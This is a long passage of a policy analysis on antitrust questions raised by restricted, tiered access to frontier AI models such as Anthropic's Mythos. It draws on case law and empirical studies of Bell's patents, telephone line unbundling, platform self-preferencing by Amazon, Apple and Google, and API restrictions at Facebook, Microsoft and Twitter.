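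The judgment is less clear about harm to outsiders. Google was concerned about the safety of its own system and its users, whereas Anthropic mainly fears attacks on third parties. An older case, *Hilti* (1991), is unhelpful to developers. Hilti, a nail gun maker, said it had obstructed rival nail makers because their products were unsafe. The court replied that a dominant company should take such concerns to the public authorities instead of removing rivals' products itself. A court might well be more lenient with a model developer, which is deciding who may use its own product rather than judging its competitors' products.

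Litigation is slow under either system. MCI sued AT&T in 1974 and got its appeal ruling nine years later, and Enel X waited seven years for a ruling from the Court of Justice. Verified defenders waited only about six months before they could apply for a Mythos model. Stucke and Ezrachi, in *Antitrust & AI supply chains*, argue that keeping a market open to challengers is far easier than reopening it after years of litigation. An ordinary case will outlast a single head start, but a lawsuit could still matter if developers keep choosing the same firms for early access.

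### Singh's case against Glasswing

In an essay for ProMarket, a publication of the University of Chicago's Stigler Center, Singh instead treats Project Glasswing as a combination of companies under Section 1, so a plaintiff would not need to prove that Anthropic is a monopolist.

On this view, the members risk taking part in a concerted refusal to deal, or group boycott. Some boycotts are illegal per se, meaning that courts condemn them without measuring their effects. Singh's example is Google, which could use Mythos to secure its browser while its competitors waited. When the model became public, the competitors' products would be easier to break into. Small security firms outside the group would similarly fall behind CrowdStrike.

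Singh also claims that some of the world's most powerful companies would share technical data and best practices in private. This could lead them to behave alike in the market, and their shared practices might become standards that newcomers struggle to meet. The US Department of Justice has said that exchanging information can break the law even without an agreement on prices.

Singh also doubts that the security reasons are always sincere, citing OpenAI's 2019 warnings about GPT-2. The feared large-scale harm did not appear. The essay proposes asking the Justice Department for a business review letter, which states whether the department intends to challenge a plan. It does not call for breaking up Glasswing.

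A serious weakness in the boycott claim is that, as far as the public record shows, Anthropic chose the members, and they did not agree among themselves to keep anyone out. In *NYNEX v. Discon* (1998), the Supreme Court limited the per se rule on group boycotts to agreements between direct competitors. A supplier that signs separate contracts with CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks has made two vertical agreements, which courts normally judge by their effects.

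Emails could change that if they showed that CrowdStrike had joined on condition that Anthropic refuse SentinelOne, and that Palo Alto Networks had agreed to the same condition knowing this. A court could then infer an agreement between the vendors. Similarly, in *Toys "R" Us v. FTC* (2000), the retailer persuaded several toy makers to limit what they sold to discount warehouse clubs, and each went along because it knew the others would. There is no public evidence of such a bargain in Glasswing.

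Terminal Railroad is a poor precedent for attacking Glasswing, even though both involve a valuable facility and a small group of users. The railroads owned the bridges and decided together who could cross, whereas Glasswing's members do not own Mythos, and Anthropic decides who else may use it.

### The rule of reason

Without a per se violation, a court would apply the rule of reason. The plaintiff first has to show substantial harm to competition. The defendant then argues that the arrangement benefits competition, and the plaintiff can answer that a less restrictive one would have achieved the same result.

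Glasswing's critics would find the first step difficult. A plaintiff would need to show that prices rose, that products got worse, or that excluded vendors lost enough business to weaken competition as a whole. But the launch terms covered members' own systems and open-source software, and rivals could soon buy GPT‑5.5.

At the second step, Anthropic could not simply argue that safety matters more than competition. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), engineers defended a ban on competitive bidding by saying that low bids led to unsafe buildings. The Supreme Court refused to consider whether competition was good for safety. One contributor to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026), a collection of expert views on safety agreements between AI developers, writes that the case arguably bars regulators from weighing safety benefits against competitive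 harm.

Anthropic could still argue, more narrowly, that restricted access benefited competition in the ordinary sense. It gave customers more choice, because Anthropic would otherwise have kept the product to itself. It could add that members were able to make their software more secure, and security is part of a product's quality.

Anthropic looks most exposed at the third step. A plaintiff could ask why it waited until August to offer outsiders Mythos scans, which it considered much safer than direct access. Building and testing the service may have taken four months, but Anthropic would need records to prove it.

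The information claim is also weaker than it looks. Courts generally apply the rule of reason to exchanges of information and are mainly concerned with prices, costs and business plans, which are quite different from the details of a software flaw. In 2014 the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) said that properly designed sharing of cyber threat information was unlikely to raise antitrust concerns. The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 exempted certain exchanges of this kind. The exemption is not permanent, because Congress wrote the law to expire in 2025 and then extended it for short periods.

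The exchange would become dangerous if members discussed which security products they planned to sell or what they would charge. Singh reasonably suggests limiting it to security risks. Singh also wants someone to check that partners use the model only to protect systems and not to improve their products. That concern has grown since June, when OpenAI began letting selected vendors build its models into products.

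### The request for an antitrust exemption

It is unclear whether any competition authority has examined Glasswing or Daybreak. The main antitrust dispute over AI safety in 2026 instead concerns an alleged agreement between developers to slow down.

On 12 September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay urging the industry to slow AI development together. The heads of OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google DeepMind responded favourably the same day. Six days later, subscribers to the four companies' chatbots sued in a federal court in California, according to *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown* (Huamani, 2026). The subscribers claim that the companies illegally agreed to slow down, which would make the subscriptions less valuable. They do not object to a company slowing down on its own, and the same distinction between joint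 and independent action would protect a developer that decides alone to restrict access to its model.

Amodei had foreseen the problem and asked the government to "issue a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations". Sam Altman of OpenAI replied that developers did not need to wait for an exemption before starting. *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (Felstead, 2025) notes that Anthropic had already asked regulators in 2024 for guidance on what kinds of safety cooperation the law allows. Earlier in 2026, senators had put a narrow exemption for AI companies into the annual defence bill, according to *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill* (Gold, 2026).

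Accounts differ on how broad an exemption the companies wanted. Amodei's phrase suggests they wanted permission for a few conversations. But Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* reports that AI companies approached Congress and federal regulators about a broad exemption that would let them coordinate a slowdown.

The administration was hostile to calls for AI antitrust exemptions. FTC chairman Andrew Ferguson said the companies were seeking "barriers to entry that will insulate their incumbency from challenge" (Godoy, 2026, *FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*), though he was giving a personal opinion and did not name Anthropic. Another senior US official was more cautious and said enforcers needed to hear more about possible safety collaborations before judging them (Law360, *EU Antitrust Chief Says AI Competition Mitigates Risk*).

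The request had little support elsewhere. Republican senator Josh Hawley told a hearing that he would never agree to an exemption, and Hanley and Rao (2026) call the request "a ruse" in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*. Most of the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's contributors opposed a formal exemption, though many wanted official guidance. Several pointed to existing tools such as business review letters. In *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*, Miller also thinks developers already have more room to cooperate than the debate suggests.

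None of this directly concerns tiered access, but a badly drafted exemption could make tiered access much more harmful. The best protection for a firm that Anthropic rejects is that OpenAI decides separately. If the developers could agree on whom to admit, a firm rejected by one might be rejected by both, and their control over access would start to resemble the joint ownership of the St Louis bridges. Most of the cooperation that Felstead describes, such as joint safety tests and reports of dangerous incidents, doesn't require developers to discuss individual customers, so an exemption could exclude those discussions and still serve its purpose.

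### What happened when Bell had to share its patents

Courts have ordered sharing often enough for economists to study what followed. One of the best studies concerns the Bell System, which ran most of America's telephone network and owned the research centre Bell Labs and the equipment maker Western Electric. The government accused Bell of shutting other companies out of the equipment market. Under a 1956 settlement, Bell stayed intact but had to license its existing patents, about 7,800, free of charge and stay out of most businesses other than telecommunications.

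*How Antitrust Enforcement Can Spur Innovation* (Watzinger, Fackler and colleagues, 2020) measured how often later inventors cited these patents. It compared each Bell patent with others from the same year and technical field that had been cited as often before the government sued in 1949. After the settlement, other companies' citations to the Bell patents rose by about 17% over five years relative to the comparison group. Young and small companies accounted for most of the increase.

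But the increase came entirely from outside telecommunications, the one market where the government had complained of foreclosure. Bell still controlled that market and continued to buy its equipment from Western Electric, so a rival could use Bell's free patents to make a better switchboard and still have almost nobody to sell it to.

That changed after the government broke up the Bell System in 1984. In *The Breakup of the Bell System and its Impact on US Innovation* (2022), Watzinger and Schnitzer find that US telecommunications patenting then rose by about a fifth, mainly because of companies unrelated to Bell. The phone companies no longer belonged to an equipment maker, so other manufacturers could win their business.

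A scanner company is better placed than those manufacturers were in 1956, because banks can buy from anyone and neither Anthropic nor OpenAI owns the banks. Access to a restricted model might therefore do more for competition in security software than the Bell patents did in telephone equipment. The danger to competition would be greater if customers could buy scans only through a developer's own platform.

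The settlement does not seem to have made Bell cut back its research, though Bell Labs turned more towards telecommunications. This is limited reassurance for AI developers, because Bell was a regulated monopoly that earned its money from telephone calls and could give patents away and remain profitable. Anthropic depends on selling access to its models. Also, any number of users can share a patent at no extra cost, while every request to a model uses chips. The Bell settlement is better evidence of what might happen if a developer published its model's parameters than of what might happen under a duty to sell access.

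### What happened when telephone companies had to share their lines

Telephone lines are a closer comparison, because usually only one company can offer service on a line at a time. From the late 1990s, American and European regulators made the established phone companies rent competitors the lines running from the exchange to customers' homes. This policy, called unbundling, let a new company offer telephone or internet service without laying its own lines to those homes.

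The most detailed British study, *Unbundling the Incumbent* (2015) by Nardotto, Valletti and Verboven, tracks local telephone areas across the United Kingdom as competitors entered some earlier than others. Entry raised the number of households with broadband only in the early years, before the market matured. It continued to improve the quality of service after that, because the entrants installed their own equipment and offered faster connections. Competition from cable, which had separate lines, increased both the number of subscribers and the quality.

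Rivals used compelled access well when they could add something of their own. A security firm with access to a restricted model could add its records of past attacks. But customers gained more from an independent network than from shared access to the old one, which suggests that a second developer with an equal model would help Birch more than a legal right to buy from the first.

Evidence on the owner's investment is less favourable to forced sharing. Grajek and Röller (2012), in *Regulation and Investment in Network Industries*, studied more than 70 phone companies in 20 European countries over ten years. Tougher access rules coincided with lower investment by established companies, by individual entrants and by the industry as a whole. Regulators also tended to demand more access where the established company had invested more, which Grajek and Röller tried to account for in their estimates.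 Companies that expect such demands have another reason to invest less.

Between 2003 and 2005, American regulators removed most of the rules that made telephone companies share their lines with rival broadband providers, providing a different test. Hazlett and Caliskan (2008), in *Natural Experiments in U.S. Broadband Regulation*, found that by the end of 2006 broadband over telephone lines had about 65% more subscribers than the earlier trend implied. That figure probably overstates the effect, because broadband was spreading fast everywhere and a straight line through a new technology's early years tends to predict too little growth. Hazlett and Caliskan also found that after deregulation telephone broadband gained ground on cable, which had never had to share its lines.

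These studies do not all measure the same policies, and regulators chose where and when to impose them, so cause and effect are hard to separate. *Broadband Investment and Regulation* (Cambini and Jiang, 2009) reviewed the earlier research and found conflicting results, but concluded that most of the evidence pointed to less investment.

The loss of investment might be larger for AI than for telephones, because a frontier model may have only a few months before a better one appears, while a telephone line can earn money for decades. If a regulator forced the price down during those months, a developer could lose most of the return it had counted on to pay for the next model.

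The effect of compelled access depends heavily on the price, however. Unbundling rules required phone companies to rent out lines at prices the regulator controlled, often below what the companies would have charged. A rule that developers must admit every qualified security firm at their normal token price would take much less from developers. They could no longer favour a particular customer or their own scanner, but they would still be paid for each use of the model. They could also still set a price that small firms could not afford.

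## Studies of platforms that compete with their own sellers

Anthropic supplies models to security firms and also sells Claude Security, a scanner that competes with theirs. Amazon, Apple and Google have been in a similar position for much longer. Each runs a marketplace or search engine that other businesses depend on and offers its own products there. Economists have measured how those businesses and their customers fared under this competition.

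### Amazon's entry into its sellers' products

When an outside seller on Amazon finds a product that sells well, Amazon can buy the same product from the manufacturer and sell it too. *Competing with Complementors* (Zhu and Liu, 2018) tracked 163,853 products that only outside sellers offered in June 2013. Ten months later, Amazon was selling 4,852 of them, or about 3%.

Amazon tended to pick products that already sold well and had good reviews. It was less likely to pick products whose sellers answered many questions from customers, which suggests that it avoided products that took work to sell. Because Amazon's picks tended to be successful already, Zhu and Liu compared each one with a product that had looked similar in June 2013 but that Amazon had not picked.

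Buyers did fairly well, since the products Amazon had started selling were priced about the same as those it had not, and their shipping cost $1.84 less on average. Those products also sold better. Their original sellers were six percentage points more likely to have stopped offering them, a modest difference given that more than 40% of sellers dropped their product even when Amazon did not sell it.

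The effect on the sellers' wider business was larger. Affected sellers cut the number of products they offered on Amazon by 24.1% relative to unaffected sellers. Amazon had entered 1.6 products per affected seller in the sample, but Zhu and Liu checked only about one product in 200, so Amazon may have entered many more. The cut may therefore be less of an overreaction than it appears from the sample.

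Some of the decline might have happened anyway, because sellers often have a more ordinary year after a hit. Amazon's internal data, which the company has since shared with economists, fit this explanation. Sellers introduced fewer new products after Amazon entered, but also after large outside merchants did.

### App developers facing Apple and Google

App developers may react before the platform's owner has released a competing product. Between 2007 and 2015, Apple released 31 apps or features that competed with outside developers on the iPhone. Google offered something similar on Android in 84% of these cases, usually after Apple. An Android developer who saw Apple release a podcast player could therefore guess that Google might release one too.

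Wen and Zhu (2019), in *Threat of platform-owner entry and complementor responses*, studied the threat of entry separately from entry itself, using three kinds of threatened Android app: flashlights, podcast players and apps that lock a device to a single task. Compared with other apps in the same categories, the threatened apps were updated 5.1% less and their prices rose by 1.8%. Their developers shifted effort to other work, updating their unthreatened apps 4% more and releasing between 3% and 10% more new ones.

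Developers with popular apps instead increased updates to the threatened apps by 7.8%, perhaps hoping to compete with Google or to be worth buying if it entered. An earlier version of the study, *How Do Complementors Respond to the Threat of Platform Owner Entry?* (2016), also covers the period after Google entered, when developers cut their work on the affected apps further.

Google Photos had the opposite effect. Google released the free photo storage and editing app in May 2015 without advance notice. *Does Platform Owner's Entry Crowd Out Innovation?* (Foerderer, Kude and colleagues, 2016) compared 1,266 photography apps with 5,700 entertainment apps for three months before and after the release. The chance that a photography app got a major update in a given month rose by 9.6 percentage points relative to the entertainment apps. This is a large increase, because major updates occurred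 in fewer than 2% of the monthly observations in the whole sample.

Foerderer and colleagues attribute much of the increase to attention. Google's release got people interested in photography apps, and their reviews gave developers new ideas and a larger audience. Accounting for the growth in reviews reduces the estimated effect by about a third. This doesn't prove that reviews led to updates, because new features also tend to attract reviews. According to the published version of *Does Platform Owner's Entry Crowd Out Innovation?*, larger and more diversified developers benefited most from the attention.

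*Sherlocking* (Leyden, 2026) examines 22 occasions between 2016 and 2021 when Apple entered a line of business on its App Store. Developers call this "sherlocking", after Sherlock, an Apple search tool that copied an outside developer's app. The study compares iPhone apps with Android apps of the same kind, which Apple's entry did not directly affect.

After Apple entered, about 22% fewer new competitors appeared, but existing apps were no more likely to leave. Many of the remaining apps started charging, even though Apple's product was free. Leyden attributes this to Apple taking the users who wanted a free app with advertisements, which led other developers to concentrate on people willing to pay. Demand for third-party apps grew on average, but demand for those most similar to Apple's did not, and it may have fallen.

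The effects behind these averages varied a lot, and in many of the 22 markets Leyden could not detect an effect on most outcomes. Apple's entry changed prices much more when it built a feature into the iPhone's operating system than when it released a separate app. The share of free apps fell by 7.6 percentage points after Apple added built-in features but hardly changed after it released separate apps.

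The 22% figure also depends on Android being a fair comparison. Wen and Zhu's results suggest that Apple's entry also worries Android developers, because they expect Google to follow. If that worry kept new apps off Android, Leyden's comparison would understate the effect on the iPhone. But Kapacinskaite's *Competing with the platform* (2024) finds that after Apple released its Files app in 2017, developers that also worked on a second platform repositioned themselves. Leyden describes them as moving effort to Android, which would make the comparison overstate the effect. It is hard to say which error is larger.

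### Why the results differ

Much of the disagreement comes from studying different responses by sellers. A developer who stops improving a flashlight app to build a weather app gives up some of the flashlight market but does not become less productive. Wen and Zhu can see this shift because they follow all of a developer's apps. They think Google's threat of entry may have prevented waste, since many apps already did the same thing, but they call the overall effect on welfare ambiguous.

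The type of product matters too. Amazon sold the same item as its outside sellers, so each sale it made could easily replace one of theirs. Google Photos was only one way to handle pictures, and someone who liked it might still want a separate app for editing portraits. Leyden's finding that the closest competitors did not benefit from the extra demand fits both cases.

Developers' reactions also depend on whether they have an alternative to the platform. In Kapacinskaite's study, those that relied on the App Store alone worked harder on their existing apps instead of moving. File-management apps from Microsoft and SanDisk, both large companies, prompted no meaningful response. Developers seem to have feared Apple for its control of the platform, not just its size.

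Competing with sellers can have different effects even on two platforms in the same industry. *Effects of platforms' entry into own marketplace* (Jamison, Tęcza and Wang, 2023) finds that Apple's new apps helped outside developers and encouraged innovation, while the results for Google were less favourable. UCLA Anderson Review describes higher sales for affected sellers when the Chinese shopping site JD.com began competing with them, but the data included only 18 new entries by the platform, too few to show that entry was the cause.

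### Search rankings, and harm to buyers

A platform can help its own products by showing them first. Farronato, Fradkin and MacKay (2023), in *Self-Preferencing at Amazon*, recruited 184 frequent Amazon shoppers and used a browser extension to record 228,281 results from their searches. Amazon's own brands, such as Amazon Basics, appeared about six places higher than other products in the same search.

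Some of that was because Amazon's products were cheaper and had more reviews. After accounting for these and other visible differences, Amazon's brands still ranked 3.8 places higher, while paying for an advertisement moved a product up by about 6.6 places. A few places can matter a lot because shoppers did not go past the first page in 72% of searches.

But the researchers, unlike Amazon, did not know how often people clicked on and bought each product. If shoppers like Amazon's batteries, a neutral ranking would also put them near the top. Waldfogel (2024) warns that such comparisons may not be convincing evidence of bias, because a platform's products can have important qualities that researchers cannot observe. The result also depends on the measure used. Three of Amazon's national marketplaces show almost no favouritism when it is measured by products' visibility across the whole site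 instead of in particular searches.

The same three economists later ran an experiment to test whether shoppers would be better off without Amazon's brands. In *Vertical Integration and Consumer Choice* (2025), the browser extension hid these brands from one randomly chosen group, random products from a second, and nothing from a third. The main analysis covers 1,579 people who each chose six everyday items, such as socks or paper towels, with a one-in-three chance of receiving one of them.

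People who could not see Amazon's brands chose products with similar prices and star ratings but far fewer reviews. They did not search longer or visit other shops more often. Farronato and colleagues estimated that removing the brands from Amazon altogether would reduce consumer surplus, the value shoppers get from their purchases beyond what they pay, by 5.4% in the categories they studied. About a tenth of that loss would come from other sellers raising their prices.

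In the economists' simulation, moving Amazon's brands down the page, as a ban on self-preferencing might require, left shoppers slightly worse off, because a substantial minority preferred those brands and would have had more trouble finding them. One of the economists, Andrey Fradkin, joined Amazon in August 2025, after the team had finished the research.

A practice can therefore hurt rivals without hurting buyers, at least for a while. Reimers and Waldfogel (2024) account for this by calling a ranking biased only if a different one could improve the combined result for sellers and consumers, for a given weighting of the two. By this standard, a ranking that shifts sales from a battery maker to Amazon Basics is not biased if shoppers gain enough from it.

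But neither this test nor the experiment covers products that developers never build because they expect the platform to copy them. The experiment followed shoppers for only eight weeks, and its simulations assume that no new products appear. Such a short study would miss a loss like the 22% drop in new apps after Apple's entry, though nobody knows how many of those missing apps would have been any good.

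### How long Google kept its advantage in shopping

Google's price-comparison service, now called Google Shopping, shows how long a ranking advantage can last when customers rarely look elsewhere. In January 2008, Google began placing its own comparison results at or near the top of its search pages in Germany and Britain, and later in eleven other European countries. It also applied rules that pushed rival comparison sites down. The European Commission found that even the best-placed rival appeared on page four on average, and that the first result on page two gets about 1% of clicks.

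After some of these demotions, traffic from Google to certain rivals suddenly fell by 85% in Britain and 92% in Germany. Traffic to Google's own service grew 45-fold in Britain over the whole period. The Commission opened its investigation in 2010, fined Google €2.42 billion in June 2017, and gave it 90 days to treat rivals equally. By then, Google had kept its advantage for more than nine years in the first two countries. The EU's highest court upheld the decision only in September 2024.

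Google responded to the order by letting rival comparison services bid for places in the box of product advertisements at the top of the page. Its own shopping service became a separate unit that had to bid as well. Rivals soon appeared in the box, but shoppers who clicked on an advertisement usually went straight to the merchant's website. In 2019, Margrethe Vestager, the EU's competition commissioner, said that merchants were getting more clicks but that rival comparison services still weren't getting much traffic.

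Rivals had lost visitors to their own sites, and the remedy gave them a way to place advertisements instead. By 2017 many of them had also spent years without the traffic they needed to improve their services or become well known. In November 2025 a Berlin court awarded one of them, Idealo, about €465 million in damages, and Google said it would appeal. Damages can compensate a company's owners, but not the shoppers who would have used a better version of its service ten years earlier.

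### The Digital Markets Act

Partly because such cases took so long, the EU passed the Digital Markets Act in 2022. It bans certain practices by very large platforms, which it calls gatekeepers, so the Commission doesn't have to prove harm to competition each time. A gatekeeper may not rank its own products more favourably than similar products from others. The Commission named Amazon a gatekeeper in September 2023, and the duties became binding in March 2024.

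*Amazon Self-preferencing in the Shadow of the Digital Markets Act* uses more than 8 million search results from 22 Amazon sites to test whether the ranking advantage of Amazon's own products changed. Over the whole period, Amazon's products ranked an average of 24 places higher than similar products from others. This is much larger than the earlier estimate of 3.8 places, perhaps because the paper controls for fewer product characteristics. Shortly after the Commission's announcement, the advantage fell from about 30 places to about 20, while other well-known brands kept their positions.

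A sudden change like this is better evidence of favouritism than the advantage itself. Amazon's batteries can't have become much less appealing within a few weeks, so Amazon probably changed how it ranked them. At least some of the earlier advantage therefore came from Amazon choosing to favour its own products, unless it overcorrected and began ranking them lower than shoppers would like.

It is less clear that the new law caused the change. The US Federal Trade Commission sued Amazon in the same month, partly over claims that it favoured its own products in search results. MLex's *Amazon dialed down self-preferencing amid EU, US scrutiny, economist says* reports that Amazon's products began disappearing from results across its global platform, although the EU's rules apply only in Europe. Most likely, both authorities had some influence. Amazon acted before the European duties were binding,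 while Google fought the Commission for years, so the threat of a clear rule may work faster than a lawsuit.

In March 2025, almost eight years after fining Google, the European Commission reached the preliminary view that Google's search results still favoured its own services, including shopping.

### What carries over to AI developers

These studies are most relevant when a developer sells both a model and a product built on it, as Anthropic and OpenAI do in coding and security. They are much less relevant to a developer that only chooses which customers get early access. When Anthropic gave Mythos Preview to a bank or a water company, it had no competing business of its own to favour. Early access might still give one bank an advantage over another, but evidence from Amazon's marketplace and Apple's App Store is not a good guide to the size of that advantage.

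Developers may enter markets that their customers have already shown to be profitable, as Amazon did. Coding and security are obvious candidates, and developers are likely to notice start-ups that do well in either. If Leyden's results carry over, the main harm would be that investors don't fund new start-ups, while few existing vendors would close. A count of bankruptcies among security firms would therefore miss most of the harm.

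Large vendors would probably suffer least. CrowdStrike sells many products besides code scanning, and a well-publicised Anthropic launch might bring it customers, as Google Photos did for bigger app developers. A small firm that sells only a scanner has no other product to shift its effort to, and its scanner is closest to the developer's own product. Pricing also matters, because Enterprise customers pay no separate fee for Claude Security and can try it almost as easily as iPhone owners can use a built-in feature.

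Being able to switch models is the closest equivalent to having a second app platform. A scanner company that hasn't built its product around one model can respond to Claude Security by moving to OpenAI, if OpenAI gives it access.

Banks may also benefit from a developer's entry. If Claude Security finds flaws as well as an independent scanner and costs less, a bank is better off even if the independent company loses its business. The bank is worse off if Anthropic keeps the better model for itself and the independent company would have used it to build a better scanner. Measuring that loss would require comparing the two scanners on the same model, and nobody has published such a comparison.

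The Google Shopping case suggests that equal access may not be enough as a remedy. An equal right to use a restricted model helps a company little if the permitted uses don't include its product, and Anthropic's rules still don't permit use in security chatbots.

However, the platforms had far more captive users than any AI developer has. Google handled more than 90% of searches in most European countries, and during the period Leyden studied, the App Store was practically the only way to get an app onto an iPhone. Apple could discourage developers from making a new app just by announcing a similar one. A bank, by contrast, can buy security scans from many companies, some of which can choose between at least two developers' models. A security start-up that loses Anthropic's support may therefore still have both a supplier and customers.

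AI products also change much faster. Google kept its shopping results at the top of the page for nine years without needing a new invention. Anthropic released four versions of Mythos between April and November 2026, and OpenAI had a comparable model on sale within weeks of the first. To keep a similar advantage for nine years, a developer would have to stay ahead through dozens of releases or find another way to keep the customers it won.

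## What happens when software interfaces are opened to some firms and closed to others

Facebook, now Meta, let outside developers use its data for years. It then shut most of them out, citing privacy, but let some large companies keep their access. This is probably the closest historical parallel to tiered access, because one company restricted an input for a protective reason and chose the exceptions itself.

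### Friends' data on Facebook

From 2007, outside apps could use Facebook's APIs for free. When someone installed a music app, for example, the app could read data about that person's friends, show which of them already used it, and help invite the rest. This gave start-ups a cheap way to find customers.

In April 2014 Facebook announced a new version of its main API that withheld data about users' friends, and the change took full effect in spring 2015. From then on, an app could see a user's friends only if they also used the app.

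Facebook had a real privacy problem. *Facebook Platform and API access*, part of a study by the UK's competition authority, describes a personality quiz that about 300,000 people installed. The quiz also collected data on tens of millions of their friends, and its maker shared the data with Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy.

But not every company lost access. The evidence comes from internal Facebook documents that the UK Parliament's DCMS Committee published and discussed in *Disinformation and ‘fake news’* (2019). The committee got them from Six4Three, a developer that had sued Facebook after losing the data its app relied on. A California court had sealed the documents, but the committee ordered Six4Three's founder to hand them over when he visited London.

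Facebook called the exempt apps "whitelisted". Netflix wrote in February 2015 that it would be whitelisted for "getting all friends, not just connected friends". In March a Facebook employee told Lyft that its app had access to all mutual friends. Facebook's standard contract let it end such access at any time.

Facebook was managing 5,200 whitelisted apps in November 2013. This figure predates the announcement of the new API and may include apps with other special permissions, so it doesn't show how many apps kept access to friends' data.

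The committee could not fully establish how Facebook chose the exempt companies, but money seems to have played a part. In 2012 Mark Zuckerberg, Facebook's chief executive, suggested charging developers to use the platform and giving them credit for any other revenue they brought in. In 2013 an employee discussing an exemption for the Royal Bank of Canada asked whether the bank had a budget tied to it. A colleague replied that the bank's advertising campaign would be among the biggest of its kind ever run in Canada.

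Facebook denied giving major advertisers preferential access to data, according to The Washington Post's *Facebook allegedly offered advertisers special access to users’ data and activities* (2018). It also called the documents "cherry-picked". The documents were evidence in a lawsuit against Facebook, so they show that some employees thought this way, but not how often the company acted on that thinking.

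The exemptions also weaken the privacy argument. Netflix customers' friends had not agreed to share their data any more than quiz-takers' friends had. Netflix was less likely to pass the data to a political consultancy, but it could still see information about people who had never dealt with it. By contrast, the danger of an AI model that can write working attacks depends largely on who uses it, so choosing its users can serve the stated purpose of restricting it.

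### Competitors that Facebook cut off

Until 4 December 2018, Facebook's rules barred apps from replicating its core functions, mainly its news feed and messaging. Facebook told the UK authority that it had rarely enforced this rule, which was meant to stop developers from free-riding on its investments. It dropped the rule the day before the parliamentary committee published the first documents.

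Two cut-offs in 2013 look more like attempts to hold back competitors. After Twitter bought the video app Vine, Facebook stopped letting Vine's users look up their Facebook friends, although other apps could still do so. Facebook also blocked an experimental service, made by the Russian company Yandex, that searched people's activity on Facebook. Facebook cited a ban on using its data in search engines, but it launched a comparable product around the same time. In an internal conversation, a Facebook employee complained that many apps wanted to "siphon off our users to competitive services".

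The lack of friend lists may have slowed Vine's growth, but within three months it was the most downloaded free app on the iPhone. It lost ground after Facebook's Instagram added video that June, and Twitter closed it in early 2017.

Smaller companies had fewer ways to cope with the wider closure in 2015. Dozens of start-ups that used Facebook data shut down, sold themselves or overhauled their businesses, according to the Benton Institute's *Facebook’s Restrictions on User Data Cast a Long Shadow*. Some would probably have failed anyway.

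There is little evidence that the exemptions gave the favoured companies a lasting lead. Netflix was already far ahead of most competitors for other reasons, and Lyft never overtook Uber.

The FTC sued Facebook in December 2020, partly over its treatment of competing apps. Judge James Boasberg of the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia dismissed the complaint in *Federal Trade Commission v. Facebook Inc* (2021) because it did not adequately show market power. He added that a general policy of refusing API access to competitors is lawful. Facebook might have broken the law by cutting off particular apps, but it had cut them off seven years before the suit, too long ago for the FTC to get an injunction.

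The law firm A&O Shearman's *Dual Facebook Enforcement Actions Dismissed In District Of Columbia* notes that the judge distinguished between revoking access and never granting it, so only a company that has lost access can hope to use the exception from the Aspen ski case. Skadden's *Facebook Rulings Are a Setback for Antitrust Regulators but May Spur Amendments* (2021) explains that the court also read that exception narrowly. In any case, a customer dropped by a developer should not wait seven years to sue.

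Boasberg let the FTC's new suit proceed without the API claims, as Next TV's *Court Allows FTC's Facebook Antitrust Suit To Proceed* reports. By the 2025 trial, the case was about Facebook's purchases of Instagram and WhatsApp. Boasberg ruled for Meta that November because the FTC had not proved that the company still had a monopoly, given its competition with TikTok and YouTube. The case ended without a decision on whether Facebook broke the law by cutting off Vine.

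### Microsoft's server protocols

In the older dispute behind the EU's 2007 judgment against Microsoft, the company had favoured its own product. Rival servers had worked with earlier versions of Windows, but for Windows 2000 Microsoft withheld key parts of the protocols, the set formats for messages between office computers and servers. In 1998 it refused a request for them from Sun Microsystems, which sold competing servers.

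Microsoft mainly argued that it was protecting its inventions, but it also cited security. In 2002 a senior executive, Jim Allchin, told a US court that disclosing some of its technology could endanger national security. An antitrust settlement that year let Microsoft withhold details that would compromise security and refuse the most sensitive protocols to firms with a history of piracy or no reasonable business need. In 2008 Microsoft published more than 30,000 pages of protocol documentation, apparently without the harm Allchin had feared.

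Excluded companies had a partial substitute in Samba, a free program that lets other servers share files with Windows computers. Its developers had worked out much of the protocols by studying the messages Windows machines sent. They got the official documentation in December 2007, after the EU judgment, but didn't release a full substitute for Microsoft's directory server until December 2012.

By then, many companies had spent a decade building their networks around Microsoft's version. This is a clearer case of entrenchment than Facebook's exemptions, because customers came to depend on the favoured product while its rivals waited.

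### Twitter's API in 2023

On 12 January 2023, soon after Elon Musk bought Twitter, independent apps for reading it, such as Tweetbot, stopped working without notice. Twitter said five days later that it was enforcing long-standing rules, and then added an explicit ban on substitutes for its own app. In February it announced that it would end free API access, which Musk blamed on abuse by scammers and people trying to manipulate opinion. By the end of March, a basic plan cost $100 a month, and large users reportedly had to pay at least $42,000 a month.

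Automated spam was a problem on Twitter, and charging for access makes spamming more expensive. But Tweetbot's customers were mostly ordinary people reading their own feeds. They saw none of Twitter's advertisements, so Twitter had a commercial reason to want them in its own app.

Twitter later made an exception for public services that post weather warnings, transport updates and emergency notices. By then New York's transit authority had stopped posting its alerts there. The authority had other ways to reach the public, so it could reject Twitter's terms and keep issuing alerts.

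Tweetbot's makers released a similar app for Mastodon, a much smaller social network, within two weeks. They could reuse their skills and much of their design, but most of their customers' contacts were still on Twitter.

### What studies of restrictions can measure

No one seems to have a good estimate of how restrictions by Facebook, Microsoft or Twitter affected dependent firms' survival or investment in them. Selective access makes these effects hard to study. Facebook kept its list of exempt companies private, so economists cannot easily tell which apps lost access. The exempt companies were also often large and successful beforehand, which makes them hard to compare with the companies that lost access.

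The best available studies look at restrictions that applied to all developers of a certain kind. In 2021, Apple began requiring iPhone apps to ask permission before tracking users across other companies' apps and websites. Many developers depended on data from this tracking to sell targeted ads. *Did Apple's App Tracking Transparency Framework Harm the App Ecosystem?* (Cheyre, Leyden and colleagues, 2024) uses data on every app available on both Apple's and Google's stores over the 18 months around the change. It compares the two stores and finds that developers mostly adapted instead of leaving.

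In 2019 Google limited targeted advertising in children's games on Android. *Ban Targeted Advertising?* compares the affected games with others before and after the change. Developers released fewer new features for the affected games, and the decline was concentrated among young firms that had few other products and depended heavily on advertising.

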